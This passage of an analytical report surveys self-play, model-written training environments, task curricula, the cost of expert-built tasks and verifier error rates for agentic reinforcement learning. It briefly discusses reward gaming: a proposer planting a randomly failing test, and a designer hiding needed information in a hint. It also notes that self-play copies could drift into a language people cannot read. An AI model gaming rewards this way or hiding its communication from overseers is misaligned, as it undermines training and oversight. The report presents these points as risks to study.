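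| None | 25.15 | 17.14 | 7.03 |
| Explorer-Zero | 59.67 | 85.07 | 42.92 |
| Human-written tasks | 62.65 | 95.71 | 49.63 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 69.20 | 98.57 | 63.26 |

Self-play alone produced 84% to 92% of the improvement that human-written tasks did. The three-point gap in AppWorld is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model, so it may be noise.

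Combining self-play with human-written tasks worked best everywhere. In AppWorld, the combination scored 6.55 points higher than human-written tasks alone and 9.53 points higher than self-play alone. This looks like partial replacement, since the model seems to have learned something from each source that it didn't get from the other. But the gains could have other explanations. The combined model had more training, with 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-written tasks. The human-written tasks were also probably unusually good preparation, because they came from the same benchmark as the test tasks.

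The human side of the AppWorld comparison was also small, with only 105 training tasks according to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models as teams of agents. Far more of the human work went into the simulation, which has nine apps that agents control through 457 functions, databases with 370,000 rows about roughly 100 invented people, and 1,780 tests of the software itself. Liu and colleagues cite five months of human effort for generating AppWorld's data, while a run of Explorer-Zero there takes roughly 29 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Once people had built AppWorld, models could take over writing more tasks for it with little compute. The next section covers whether models can also build the simulation.

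The proposer needed to interact with the environment. A simpler proposer wrote tasks from a description of AppWorld without exploring it, and the system took the solver's most common final result as the right answer. The solver reached only 29.46%, barely better than with no training. When the proposer explored AppWorld and carried out its own tasks, the figure rose to 45.83%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.67%.

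### The case for leaving human tasks behind

People who work on self-play hope it will teach models things that human data can't, as well as save money. Zhao and colleagues argue that if AI surpasses human intelligence, tasks that people set may have little left to teach it. Such a model might solve every problem that experts could think of. A proposer that improved along with the solver could keep finding harder problems, just as AlphaZero always faced an opponent of its own strength. Wei and colleagues add that agents trained on human material mostly learn to repeat and refine what programmers have already done, and won't discover new kinds of problems and solutions this way. Yu and colleagues place self-play at the centre of a proposed move from an "era of human data" to an "era of experience", in which models learn mainly from what they try themselves.

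The argument is weaker than it sounds, because people can set tasks that they can't do. An engineer can ask for a program that runs ten times faster and time the result without knowing how to write it. A mathematician can state an unproved conjecture and use Lean to check any proof. The model's pass rate on such tasks may be zero, so it needs easier ones first. AlphaProof got these by generating variants of problems that people had chosen. People seem more likely to choose the target problems and have the model generate the easier ones than to let the model choose both, at least where they care what the agent ends up able to do.

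The comparison with chess has a deeper problem, which Wei and colleagues describe themselves. In chess, the only way to beat an improving opponent is to play better chess. A proposer rewarded based on the pass rate could instead plant a test that fails at random three times out of four. The pass rate would then be 25% whatever the solver did, which is close to ideal for the proposer, and the solver would learn nothing. Banning random numbers wouldn't be enough, because the test could calculate an equally unpredictable result from the text of the solver's code.

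A proposer could also get stuck on one narrow skill without any trickery. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits. Some length will always give a success rate of a quarter, so the proposer never needs to set any other kind of task. Wei and colleagues raise both problems as theoretical possibilities and don't report either in their model. Explorer-Zero's tasks did narrow slightly. During training, the share of its AppWorld tasks that involved more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, although the steps within each task came to depend on each other more.

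Their remedy is to base the proposer's tasks on a large and varied collection of real code or documents, and to keep the proposer from drifting far from its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without fresh human text, since two copies of a model could settle on a way of communicating that people don't understand. They hope self-play will eventually produce superhuman software agents, but they don't want to run it to its limit the way AlphaZero's developers could. More compute may only make the proposer better at earning this kind of reward. To prevent that, they rely on outside material, which wouldn't be needed if compute could fully replace data.

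## Environments and task curricula written by models

Models can now write whole simulated apps like those in AppWorld, including their databases, the tools agents use and the checks that score each attempt. Researchers have also begun to adjust the difficulty of this material as the model in training improves, which they call a curriculum.

### From a website's name to a working app

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, a pipeline that produced 1,000 environments. Despite the name, its environments are ordinary programs, which GPT-5 wrote. The only human-made seed is a list of 100 popular websites. The pipeline has five stages:

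1. *Scenarios.* GPT-5 writes short descriptions of apps. One filter keeps apps that store and change records, such as shops and booking systems, and rejects sites that people only read, such as news. Another removes near-duplicates, and limits on each category stop shops from taking over the collection.
2. *Tasks.* For each app, the model writes ten things a user might want done. None of the software exists yet, so the tasks double as its requirements.
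3. *Database.* The model designs the tables that the tasks call for and fills them with invented records.
4. *Tools.* The model lists the operations an agent will need, and then writes the code for them.
5. *Checks.* For each task, the model writes a function that compares the database before and after an attempt.

One of the generated scenarios is an office system for veterinary clinics. Suppose one task is to move a dog's vaccination from Tuesday to Thursday. The database then needs tables for pets and appointments, a booking on Tuesday and a free slot on Thursday. The agent needs one tool that finds appointments and another that moves them. The check tests whether the appointment's row has the new date.

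The finished apps average 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. They average 129 records each, far less data than AppWorld contains.

The pipeline runs each piece of software it writes. If the code fails, a model summarises the error and GPT-5 tries again using that summary, up to five times. More than 85% of the components worked on the first try. But running the code only catches errors that stop the program. If the rescheduling tool moved the vaccination but left the Tuesday slot marked as taken, nothing would crash. When Wang and colleagues had two other models look for bugs in 100 of the environments, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. Many of these bugs affected only unusual inputs, but the two models judged that bugs made 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible.

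Because of such faults, GPT-5 makes the final decision on whether an attempt succeeded, based on the function's findings and the trajectory. For example, if an agent is asked to create a record that already exists, the database won't change, and a simple comparison would wrongly count the attempt as a failure.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments and tested them on tool-use tasks from elsewhere. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call tools correctly, and from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. They also trained the same model on the same tasks with tool responses made up by GPT-5 instead of produced by running code. That version scored lower on both tests, so running the code seems to have helped.

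The environments probably account for only part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also cut each trajectory down to its most recent turns during training, to match what the agent would see in use. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 54.9 to 64.5 on BFCL with this step, but only to 55.4 without it. The gains were also concentrated on easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the simplest group of BFCL tasks and by 1.1 on the hardest.

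### What other pipelines start from

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds apps from existing tasks. A model reads a request, infers what kind of app it belongs to, and writes that app. A second model sends the app 100 test calls, some deliberately invalid, while a third inspects the code and the results. The pipeline discards apps that behave correctly in fewer than 85% of the tests.

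*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses much more real material. It starts from specifications of real online tools and from product requirement documents, where companies describe what a product should do. An agent then searches the web for real data to fill each database. The pipeline makes some tasks by picking a chain of tools in which one needs another's output, running the chain, and having a model write a request that the chain would answer. For other tasks, a model writes the request first and then a program that solves it. The pipeline keeps a task only if an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts. This removes broken tasks, but it also removes any that are too hard for that agent.

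| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler | Agent-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made seed | Names of 100 websites | Tasks from two existing collections | Tool specifications, tool and product documents, web data |
| Verifier | Model-written code, with GPT-5 making the decision | Model-written functions, one for each condition | Model-written scripts, or model-written criteria that a model applies |
| Environments | 1,000 | 191 | 1,978 |
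| Trajectories from a stronger model | None | About 9,000 | 40,000 |
| Own result for Qwen3-8B | 53.8 → 65.9 (BFCL v3) | 28.9 → 41.9 (BFCL v3, multi-turn part) | 40.4 → 51.4 (BFCL v4) |
| BFCL v4 score in Dong and colleagues' tests | 40.0 | 47.6 | 51.4 |

The teams' own results aren't comparable, though they look similar, because the test conditions differed. On the multi-turn part of BFCL v3, Qwen3-8B scored 28.9 in Song and colleagues' tests and 43.9 in Wang and colleagues' before either team trained it. That 15-point gap is larger than the improvement either team reports.

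The last row of the table is fairer because Dong and colleagues tested all three models the same way, though they were comparing rivals with their own system. In that row, Agent World Model shows no gain over the untrained model, which scored 40.4. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues made models call every tool through an intermediate tool, which only the trained model had practised. On BFCL's single-turn questions, the untrained model scored about 60 that way, but between 81 and 90 in Dong and colleagues' tests. Much of the reported improvement may therefore have come from getting used to the format.

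The other two systems also used trajectories from stronger models, an input separate from the environments. In tests by Song and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL by 8.7 points. When the model imitated trajectories first, the total gain was 13.0 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.4 and 13.3 points, so the smallest model learned little from the environments without examples to copy.

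The amount of human-made seed material varies greatly. A hundred website names is very little, but the names are useful only because GPT-5 learned from human text what such sites do. The generated scenarios include Gmail, Jira and OpenTable, alongside invented businesses. Agent-World builds each environment from its own real specification or document, so the collection can't expand without more of them. daVinci-Env depends even more directly on human work, since it builds over 45,000 software containers from more than 10,000 code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported generating thousands of environments for its V3.2 model, but Wang and colleagues note that it released neither the environments nor the pipeline, so outsiders can't check their quality.

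### Whether more environments keep helping

All three teams found that more environments gave better results, with diminishing returns where they tested enough sizes to tell. Training on only ten of Wang and colleagues' environments made the 4-billion-parameter model perform worse than before, probably because it became too specialised. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. Wang and colleagues lacked the compute to train on all 1,000.

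Song and colleagues found that scores rose fastest between zero and 20 environments, and more slowly after that. Training on only half of their environments gave scores of about 32 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, compared with 34.9 for the full set and 25.4 for no training. It made little difference whether that half was the most or the least similar to the test. This suggests the model was learning general habits of tool use, which it can pick up from a moderate number of environments.

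Dong and colleagues tested the widest range of environment counts. Their model's average score across four tests rose from 18.4 with no environments to 38.5 with 1,978, and most of the improvement came before the count reached 500. Half of the gain came from the web search test, where the score rose from 7 to 47. The starting score is that of the untrained model, so the rise includes the effect of training at all, as well as any effect of adding more environments.

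Each new environment seems to add less than the one before, at least for models of this size and environments of this kind, but these results don't show that the gains stop at some number of environments. Dong and colleagues' curve also can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of more human documents, because their pipeline used both to make each new environment.

### Making the tasks harder as the model improves

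The simplest way to keep tasks from becoming too easy is to make their difficulty adjustable. RLVE, a collection from 2025, has 400 hand-built environments whose difficulty adapts to the model. A sorting environment, for instance, could use longer lists as the model improves. The environments can generate as many problems as training needs, but only of the kinds people designed.

Dong and colleagues have an agent study where the trained model fails and write instructions for new tasks that target those weaknesses. One round raised their 14-billion-parameter model from 52.4 to 54.9 on BFCL v4, and a second raised it to 55.8. They don't compare this with the same amount of extra training on ordinary tasks, so the gains may not come from the targeting.

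Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, decide separately how to rewrite each task. They start with 100 existing command-line tasks and measure how often the current model solves each one. A rewrite can make the task harder, make it easier, or change its details at about the same difficulty. It can also stay with the same skills ("in depth") or move to neighbouring ones ("in breadth"), which makes six options. The system predicts the new pass rate for each option. A harder version in depth lowers the prediction by 0.25, an easier one raises it by 0.25, and changes in breadth have 65% of that effect. Each predicted pass rate p then gets a score:

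score = exp(−(p − 0.5)² ÷ 0.08)

The score is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.46 when p is 0.25 or 0.75. An optimisation program chooses among the options, mainly by this score. A model rewrites the instruction, data, reference solution, tests and container together. The new task enters training only if its reference solution passes its tests.

One of the original tasks was to deploy a logging service and monitor its health, and the model never succeeded. In the easier version, the model is given log files and has to find repeated restarts and count the errors. Another task, merging data files, had a pass rate of 100%. Its new version adds strict rules about row order and missing values.

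Wu and colleagues say that the shifts of 0.25 are working assumptions. Their case studies give predicted rather than measured pass rates for the new tasks, so it isn't clear how many tasks ended up at the intended difficulty.

They compared the method with three fixed recipes, which rewrite every task according to the same instructions. Each method supplied 100 tasks for training a 35-billion-parameter model, which they then tested on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

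| Training tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Best fixed recipe on each test | 46.8% | 27.3% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% |

Training on rewritten tasks produced most of the improvement, and choosing the rewrite for each task added a little over two points. Wu and colleagues didn't train a model on the 100 original tasks, so the results don't show whether the rewritten tasks were better than the originals.

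### Training the model that writes the environments

In the systems so far, the model that writes the environments doesn't learn from the results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, train it as well. As in self-play, one model has both roles. As designer, it reads a passage from a document and writes an environment based on it, along with a hint that may explain the key idea but not give the answer. As solver, it plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The designer's reward depends partly on the difference:

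regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one generated game, the solver always failed without the hint and always succeeded with it, so the regret was 1. If the solver succeeds either way, the environment is too easy and the regret is zero. It is also zero if the solver fails either way, for example because the environment is broken. Regret can therefore help distinguish a hard environment from an impossible one when the pass rate without the hint is zero in both.

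A designer could exploit the measure by leaving essential information out of the game and putting it in the hint, which would produce high regret without teaching the solver much. However, regret determines only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the solver's success rate and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%.

For a comparison on games and puzzles, Liu and colleagues trained the same models on RLVE's hand-built environments and on a fixed set that the same model had written in advance. These are average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles:

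| Training environments | 4B model | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed, model-written | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE, hand-built | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

At every size, the hand-built environments did better than the fixed model-written set, and SPADE did better than both. This is good evidence that model-written environments can replace hand-built ones for this kind of training, provided the model writing them keeps adapting. It is weaker evidence that people write better environments than models do when neither adapts, because the hand-built environments in RLVE adjust their difficulty and the fixed model-written set doesn't.

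SPADE's 5.3-point lead over RLVE at 30 billion parameters also somewhat overstates its advantage, because training on RLVE pushed that model below its starting score on four of the eight tests. If RLVE had left those scores unchanged, the lead would have been about 4.1 points. With the two smaller models, RLVE scored higher than SPADE on both mathematics competitions.

When Liu and colleagues used SPADE to generate tool-use environments, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 41.8, compared with the 41.9 that Song and colleagues reported for EnvScaler on BFCL v3. Test conditions again differ, but training the designer hasn't yet shown a clear advantage over a good fixed collection of environments for tool use.

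SPADE also needed human text. Its designer worked from 15,000 documents, which covered mathematics and science for the games and code for the tools. Without the documents, the games became almost identical. Their Vendi score, the measure of variety from the last section, fell from 0.68 to 0.04 per environment, equivalent to about four distinct kinds in a hundred games. A version that kept the documents but didn't train the designer scored 0.70, so the variety came from the human writing. Training the designer helped to set the difficulty, but even late in training, only about a third of the games had success rates between 20% and 80%.

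### What generation costs

GPT-5 cost Wang and colleagues $57.09 per 100 samples, including $2.21 for the checks. That is about 57 cents for an environment with ten tasks, or about 77 cents if the $2.21 covers checks on 100 single tasks instead of 100 environments. Either way, all 1,000 environments would have cost less than $800.

Building an environment with EnvScaler costs about $1.02, and each task, with its starting data and checks, adds 6 cents. Three quarters of the $1.02 pays for test calls, and the rest pays for writing the environment. At these rates, the collection of 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks would have cost around $640.

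Wu and colleagues report that Envs-FORGE and the three fixed recipes used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens per 100 verified environments. The 2.88 million figure is for Envs-FORGE, or about 29,000 tokens per environment. It may contain an error, because the two parts they list, for prompts and final responses, add up to only 2.48 million. Both parts cover writing the tasks, and Wu and colleagues don't say that they counted the model's attempts at the original tasks, which the method needs to estimate pass rates. Those attempts could take far more tokens than the writing. Eight attempts at each of 100 tasks would take 40 million tokens, at the illustrative length of 50,000 tokens per attempt used earlier.

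The published prices also leave out the researchers' time and the compute for training on the environments. Wang and colleagues' longest runs had 96 steps of up to 1,024 attempts each, or at most about 98,000 attempts, on environments that cost a few hundred dollars to write. Writing the environments is therefore probably a small part of the total cost. The published prices are far below what people charge to build tasks by hand, which the next section covers.

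## Expert judgment and the price of a task

An AI lab can have a model write a task for less than a dollar, yet labs pay outside companies hundreds or thousands of dollars for a single task built by people. The sellers say this is because experts know things that no amount of computing would produce, but they have an interest in saying so. Mechanize and Trajectory Labs both build environments for AI labs. Mercor hires professionals to train models, and Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that it had also bought an environment company. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who shares the sellers' view, is an investor in Mechanize. Barber and Denain are less one-sided because they interviewed people at labs that use the tasks as well as at startups that sell them.

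### What experts know that records leave out

Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about companies that sell training data, gives the example of a manager who tells an AI agent that she wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks it to arrange the trip. The agent has to work out from chats, emails and a calendar whom she means and when to meet. A program can easily check that the agent sent an email, but it is harder to check whether the email went to the right person or whether the manager would be happy with the trip. Data companies therefore ask experts to turn such requirements into a *rubric*, a list of separate conditions for scoring an attempt. Some tasks need 40 or 50 conditions, and a few need around 100.

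Some of these companies also buy the old emails and business records of bankrupt firms, which help make a simulated office realistic. The records show what employees did but rarely why, so the companies still need people who have done the work.

*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), written for Mechanize, argues that the bottleneck to further AI progress is experts' tacit knowledge, meaning skill they haven't written down. Its example is an infrastructure engineer, who keeps large computer systems running. A configuration can pass every simple test and still collapse under heavy traffic, depend on a single machine or leave a security hole. Engineers learn to anticipate such problems, and a task can teach an agent to do the same only if the task's designer thought of them. Besiroglu and colleagues want full-time specialists to design these tasks, because contractors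 who come and go lack the context to imitate months of work.

They also point out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used more training compute than the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 could write essays and code, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. The comparison is a good reason not to judge training by compute alone, but it shows only that the subject of the training matters, and a model could in principle write tasks on the right subject.

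Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell scientific datasets, gives a better reason to doubt that recordings of experts would be enough. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that even when we can watch a person do a job well, it's hard to know whether other approaches would have worked. An agent in training will try many of those approaches, and training it requires some way to score them.

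### A week's work on one task

Mechanize says that one engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish, and that a typical task takes about a week. The engineer looks for something that current models do badly, writes the instruction, and combines ordinary tests with a rubric for a judging model. Engineers rarely write the code themselves, because coding agents do that faster. Coming up with an idea and a first version of the verifier is usually easier than the rest of the work.

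The engineer spends most of the week finding out why models fail, reading many trajectories and deciding whether each failure shows a real weakness in the model or a mistake in the task. In one of Mechanize's examples of a bad task, the verifier required a particular parameter name that the model had no way to determine. In another, the model was told to push the finished work to the main branch. It made its own copy of the repository and pushed the work there, so the verifier found nothing and gave it a zero. A failure would be worth training on if, for example, the model settled an ambiguous design question by itself when it should have asked the people affected.

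As with the leap-day bug, a pass rate can't show that a model is only guessing. At Mechanize, noticing the guessing is mainly the engineer's job, although the company already automates part of the process and expects to automate more.

Mechanize's hiring suggests that this work doesn't always require much experience. Its job advertisement, *Junior Software Engineer*, invites applications from new graduates and people with up to two years' experience, and doesn't ask for any background in AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Besiroglu and colleagues that environments need "the world's finest talent". A talented beginner may well be able to do the job after some training, and Mechanize does pay for talent. But in software, at least, the expensive input seems to be a week of careful attention more than decades of accumulated knowledge.

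### Shortages of experts and of good management

Sellers disagree about whether experts are hard to find. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding them "isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and controlling the quality of their work. Several other interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks. For instance, contractors may secretly have a language model do the work, and a lab needs supervisors who can detect this.

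Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs described to Transformer a shortage of red teamers, people who break into systems to expose their weaknesses. His company needs them to design environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Both accounts can be true, because there are far more competent accountants and programmers than people who can invent new attacks on the best models.

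Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says labs want three to four times as much expert work as his company can supply, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on reporting by Fast Company. Mercor advertises average pay of $111 an hour, while AI trainers in general average $31. This premium may mostly reflect what professionals can earn elsewhere. One doctor who works for Mercor says its hourly rate matches his pay as a doctor.

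Labs don't always use expert hours well. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says that soon after she joined a project for a leading lab, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, while the number of workers tripled. Workers who ran over the limit went unpaid. One project can't show how common this is, but a lab that buys expert time on these terms may get hurried answers instead of careful judgment.

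### Why expensive compute favours expensive tasks

Erdil and colleagues arrive at the $2,400 of compute that a bad task would waste by starting with the price of a long attempt. In August 2025, xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its model Grok 4, and Erdil and colleagues treat this as the value of the compute, since a lab could otherwise sell it to customers at that price. They put an attempt at a demanding task at around 100,000 tokens then, and expected 500,000 a year later, based on a trend of fivefold growth per year. With 64 attempts per task:

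500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per training run

They assume that a lab uses each task five times across its experiments and final training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. At the earlier length of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480, which is roughly where they get their claim that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a lower, rough estimate of $10 to $1,000 for the compute used to train on one hard software task, though a reader replied that this was probably too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. The $15 price also includes the seller's profit, so a lab with chips to spare may pay much less. But even if Erdil and colleagues overestimate the compute by a factor of three, a lab would still spend $800 on compute for each task, and saving $100 on the task's quality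 could lose the lab more than it saves.

Erdil and colleagues then infer, less convincingly, that a lab should increase its spending on tasks in proportion to its spending on compute. Expensive compute does make a better task more valuable, but the right amount to spend also depends on how much each extra dollar improves the task. If a $300 task taught a model nearly as much as a $3,000 one, the cheaper task would be the better buy even if the lab spent $2,400 on compute to train on it. They give no measurements of how much tasks improve with spending.

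### What labs pay

In the same essay, Erdil and colleagues forecast that within about a year, or by roughly August 2026, labs would probably be spending a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models. Most prices reported since the forecast are lower. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees, including a researcher at a newer AI lab, put the usual range at $200 to $2,000. Some complex software tasks cost $20,000, but these are rare.

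Prices from late 2026 come mostly from China and are for a somewhat different product, which doesn't necessarily include a verifier or a working environment. According to Huxiu, data with a user's recorded actions sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan per item (about $150 to $440), and recordings of a complete piece of office work sell for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). Sellers base their prices largely on how many hours an expert needs and what the expert would normally earn.

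Pay at Mechanize fits the forecast better. Its entry-level job listing, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, offers $300,000 a year. At one task a week, that is about $6,000 in pay per task, before compute, management or rejected work. The selling price can't be worked out from this, because a company can sell the same task to several labs. Three labs paying $2,000 each would cover the engineer's week. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that selling a finished product again costs almost nothing, and that American vendors sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs. Two founders, whom Barber and Denain interviewed separately, said a lab that wants a task to itself pays four to five times the ordinary price. The premium may just make up for the vendor's lost sales.

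So the forecast seems to have been right for the most elaborate tasks and some exclusive ones, but too high for a typical task. Labs also kept using large numbers of cheap tasks, which Erdil and colleagues expected them to move away from. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $2,000 each, those tasks would have cost about $49 million. Kourabi and Patel also describe a public pipeline that started from 450,000 code changes and automatically selected and tested 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the total. They expect that leading labs do something similar.

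A simulated app can cost far more than a task. Kourabi and Patel say that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. But a lab can set hundreds of tasks in one app. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack replica would add $1,000 to the cost of each, and the website about $67.

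### What labs spend in total

Vendors' revenue is the best available evidence on total spending. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, so its annual rate was about 3.4 times the 2025 total. Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report from August 2026, gives annual revenue rates of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. These figures include payments to contractors and cover a lot of work other than environments, such as experts' ratings of model answers.

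Compute also costs far more in these newer figures. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what those three vendors together take in over a year. Epoch AI also reports testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Some of this compute serves customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in training costs. The vendor total also leaves out Surge, which has passed $1 billion in revenue, and the data that labs make in-house. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion a year for all training data by 2025, but warns that there are no good statistics.

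Growth rates are more favourable to Erdil and colleagues. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and Mercor's revenue has grown at a similar pace. Mercor may be taking business from other vendors, but labs don't appear to be economising on experts as they buy more compute.

### One task, four costs

The figures so far allow a comparison of what a lab pays to write, screen, buy and train on a single task. A model that uses about 29,000 tokens to write a task, as Envs-FORGE does, would cost 43 cents at $15 per million tokens. The lab can then run 64 trial attempts to see whether the difficulty is suitable. The table shows the costs for both lengths of attempt that Erdil and colleagues consider:

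| Step | 100,000 tokens per attempt | 500,000 tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the task | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| 64 trial attempts | $96 | $480 |
| An expert builds the task | $200–$2,000 | $200–$2,000 |
| Training, five uses of 64 attempts | $480 | $2,400 |

Checking whether a generated task is usable costs at least 200 times as much as writing it, and some candidates will fail. About a third of SPADE's games had middling success rates late in training. If the same share of candidates is usable, each usable task costs about $290 with the shorter attempts. If only one in 20 is usable, the cost rises to about $1,900, close to the top of the range for expert tasks. A lab can save money by checking in stages, since the first eight attempts cost only $12 and will identify many tasks that are too easy.

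Expert tasks also need trial attempts, so a fair comparison adds the same screening and training costs to both kinds of task. If the first candidate is usable in each case, then with short attempts the generated task costs about $576 in total and the expert task costs between $776 and $2,576. The expert task is then worth buying only if it teaches the model at least 35% more, or about four and a half times as much at the highest price. With long attempts, the generated task costs about $2,880 and the expert task between $3,080 and $4,880, so the expert task has to teach only 7% to 69% more.

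This is the sound part of Mechanize's argument. As attempts get longer, the price of the task becomes a smaller share of the total, and even a modest advantage in quality justifies hiring an expert. Cheaper compute would have the opposite effect. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate, based on the cost of answering science questions, that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $96 screening would cost about $7 a year later. A lab won't save that much, because it has to screen tasks with the model it is training, which is usually new and expensive.

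The comparison doesn't measure how much more an expert task teaches, and trial attempts can't measure that either. A direct test would train two copies of a strong model with the same compute, one on bought tasks and one on generated tasks, and compare them on real work. The experiments in the previous two sections come closest to this test. Generated tasks did well in several of them, but the experiments used small or mid-sized models and public benchmarks, and none included week-long expert tasks like those Mechanize sells.

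### Better today, or irreplaceable?

Labs know how to generate tasks but still pay for expert ones, which suggests that expert work adds something today. Huxiu reports that labs now measure whether purchased data improved a model and blacklist vendors whose data is bad. But labs would still buy expert tasks today even if they expected models to take over the work next year.

Labs already combine human-made data with model-generated data. According to Huxiu, a lab that buys 100,000 human-made items may have a model vary them until it has 300,000. Kourabi and Patel report that people now write most rubrics, but they expect model-written ones to improve. ChinaTalk suggests that purchased environments lose value as models get better, until a lab might as well have GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, build the environments instead.

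The vendors themselves use a lot of compute. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). The salary figure probably excludes the experts, who are contractors, so the comparison doesn't show that machines have taken over most of the work. Mercor pays the experts about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

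Experts are also finding it harder to set tasks that models can't do. A linguist who helped train OpenAI's o3 told The Information that he used to come up with three or four such tasks a week, but managed only one or two with GPT-5. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, writes problems that he believes no model will solve for two years, and ChatGPT then answers them in half an hour.

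A rising price per task can therefore mean either that expert knowledge is becoming more valuable or that experts have less left to teach the model. If the linguist worked 40 hours a week at Mercor's average rate, each of his tasks would have cost between $1,110 and $1,480 with o3, and between $2,220 and $4,440 with GPT-5. Mechanize's forecast of a few thousand dollars per task would then have come true because an expert's hour was producing less that the model could learn from.

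It doesn't seem to be running out everywhere. The linguist and the mathematician were writing questions, which a model can answer by thinking for longer. Mechanize's engineers still find failures in long pieces of work, although the company tells new employees to take their first idea and make it ten times harder. The Decoder reports that even GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, succeeds only about 30% of the time in complex bioinformatics analyses, one of the areas Andrew Ho has chosen for his datasets. That is a good pass rate for training if somebody can tell which analyses are right.

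## Whether compute can build a reliable verifier

A lab that trains on successful attempts depends on the verifier to identify them. When success is rare, even a verifier with a low error rate can accept a large share of wrong attempts. Suppose a model gets 2% of its attempts at a hard task right, and the verifier accepts all of those but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 2,000 right ones and 980 wrong ones, so about 67% of the accepted attempts are right. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, it accepts 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, and the share that are right falls to about 9%.

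| Attempts that are right | Share right if the verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts | 0.1% of wrong attempts | 0.01% of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Running ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many accepted solutions, both correct and incorrect, so the share that are correct would stay the same. Only a better verifier raises that share. Rejecting correct solutions does less harm if it happens at random, because the lab can make up for the losses by running more attempts. But if the test rejects every fix except the maintainer's own, more attempts won't get other correct fixes accepted.

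Reinforcement learning tolerates random verifier errors fairly well, since it averages over many attempts. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a verifier with up to 15% wrong labels still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. It also cites a proof that noisy rewards push training in the wrong direction only when the verifier accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones. Both results apply to a fixed set of tasks.

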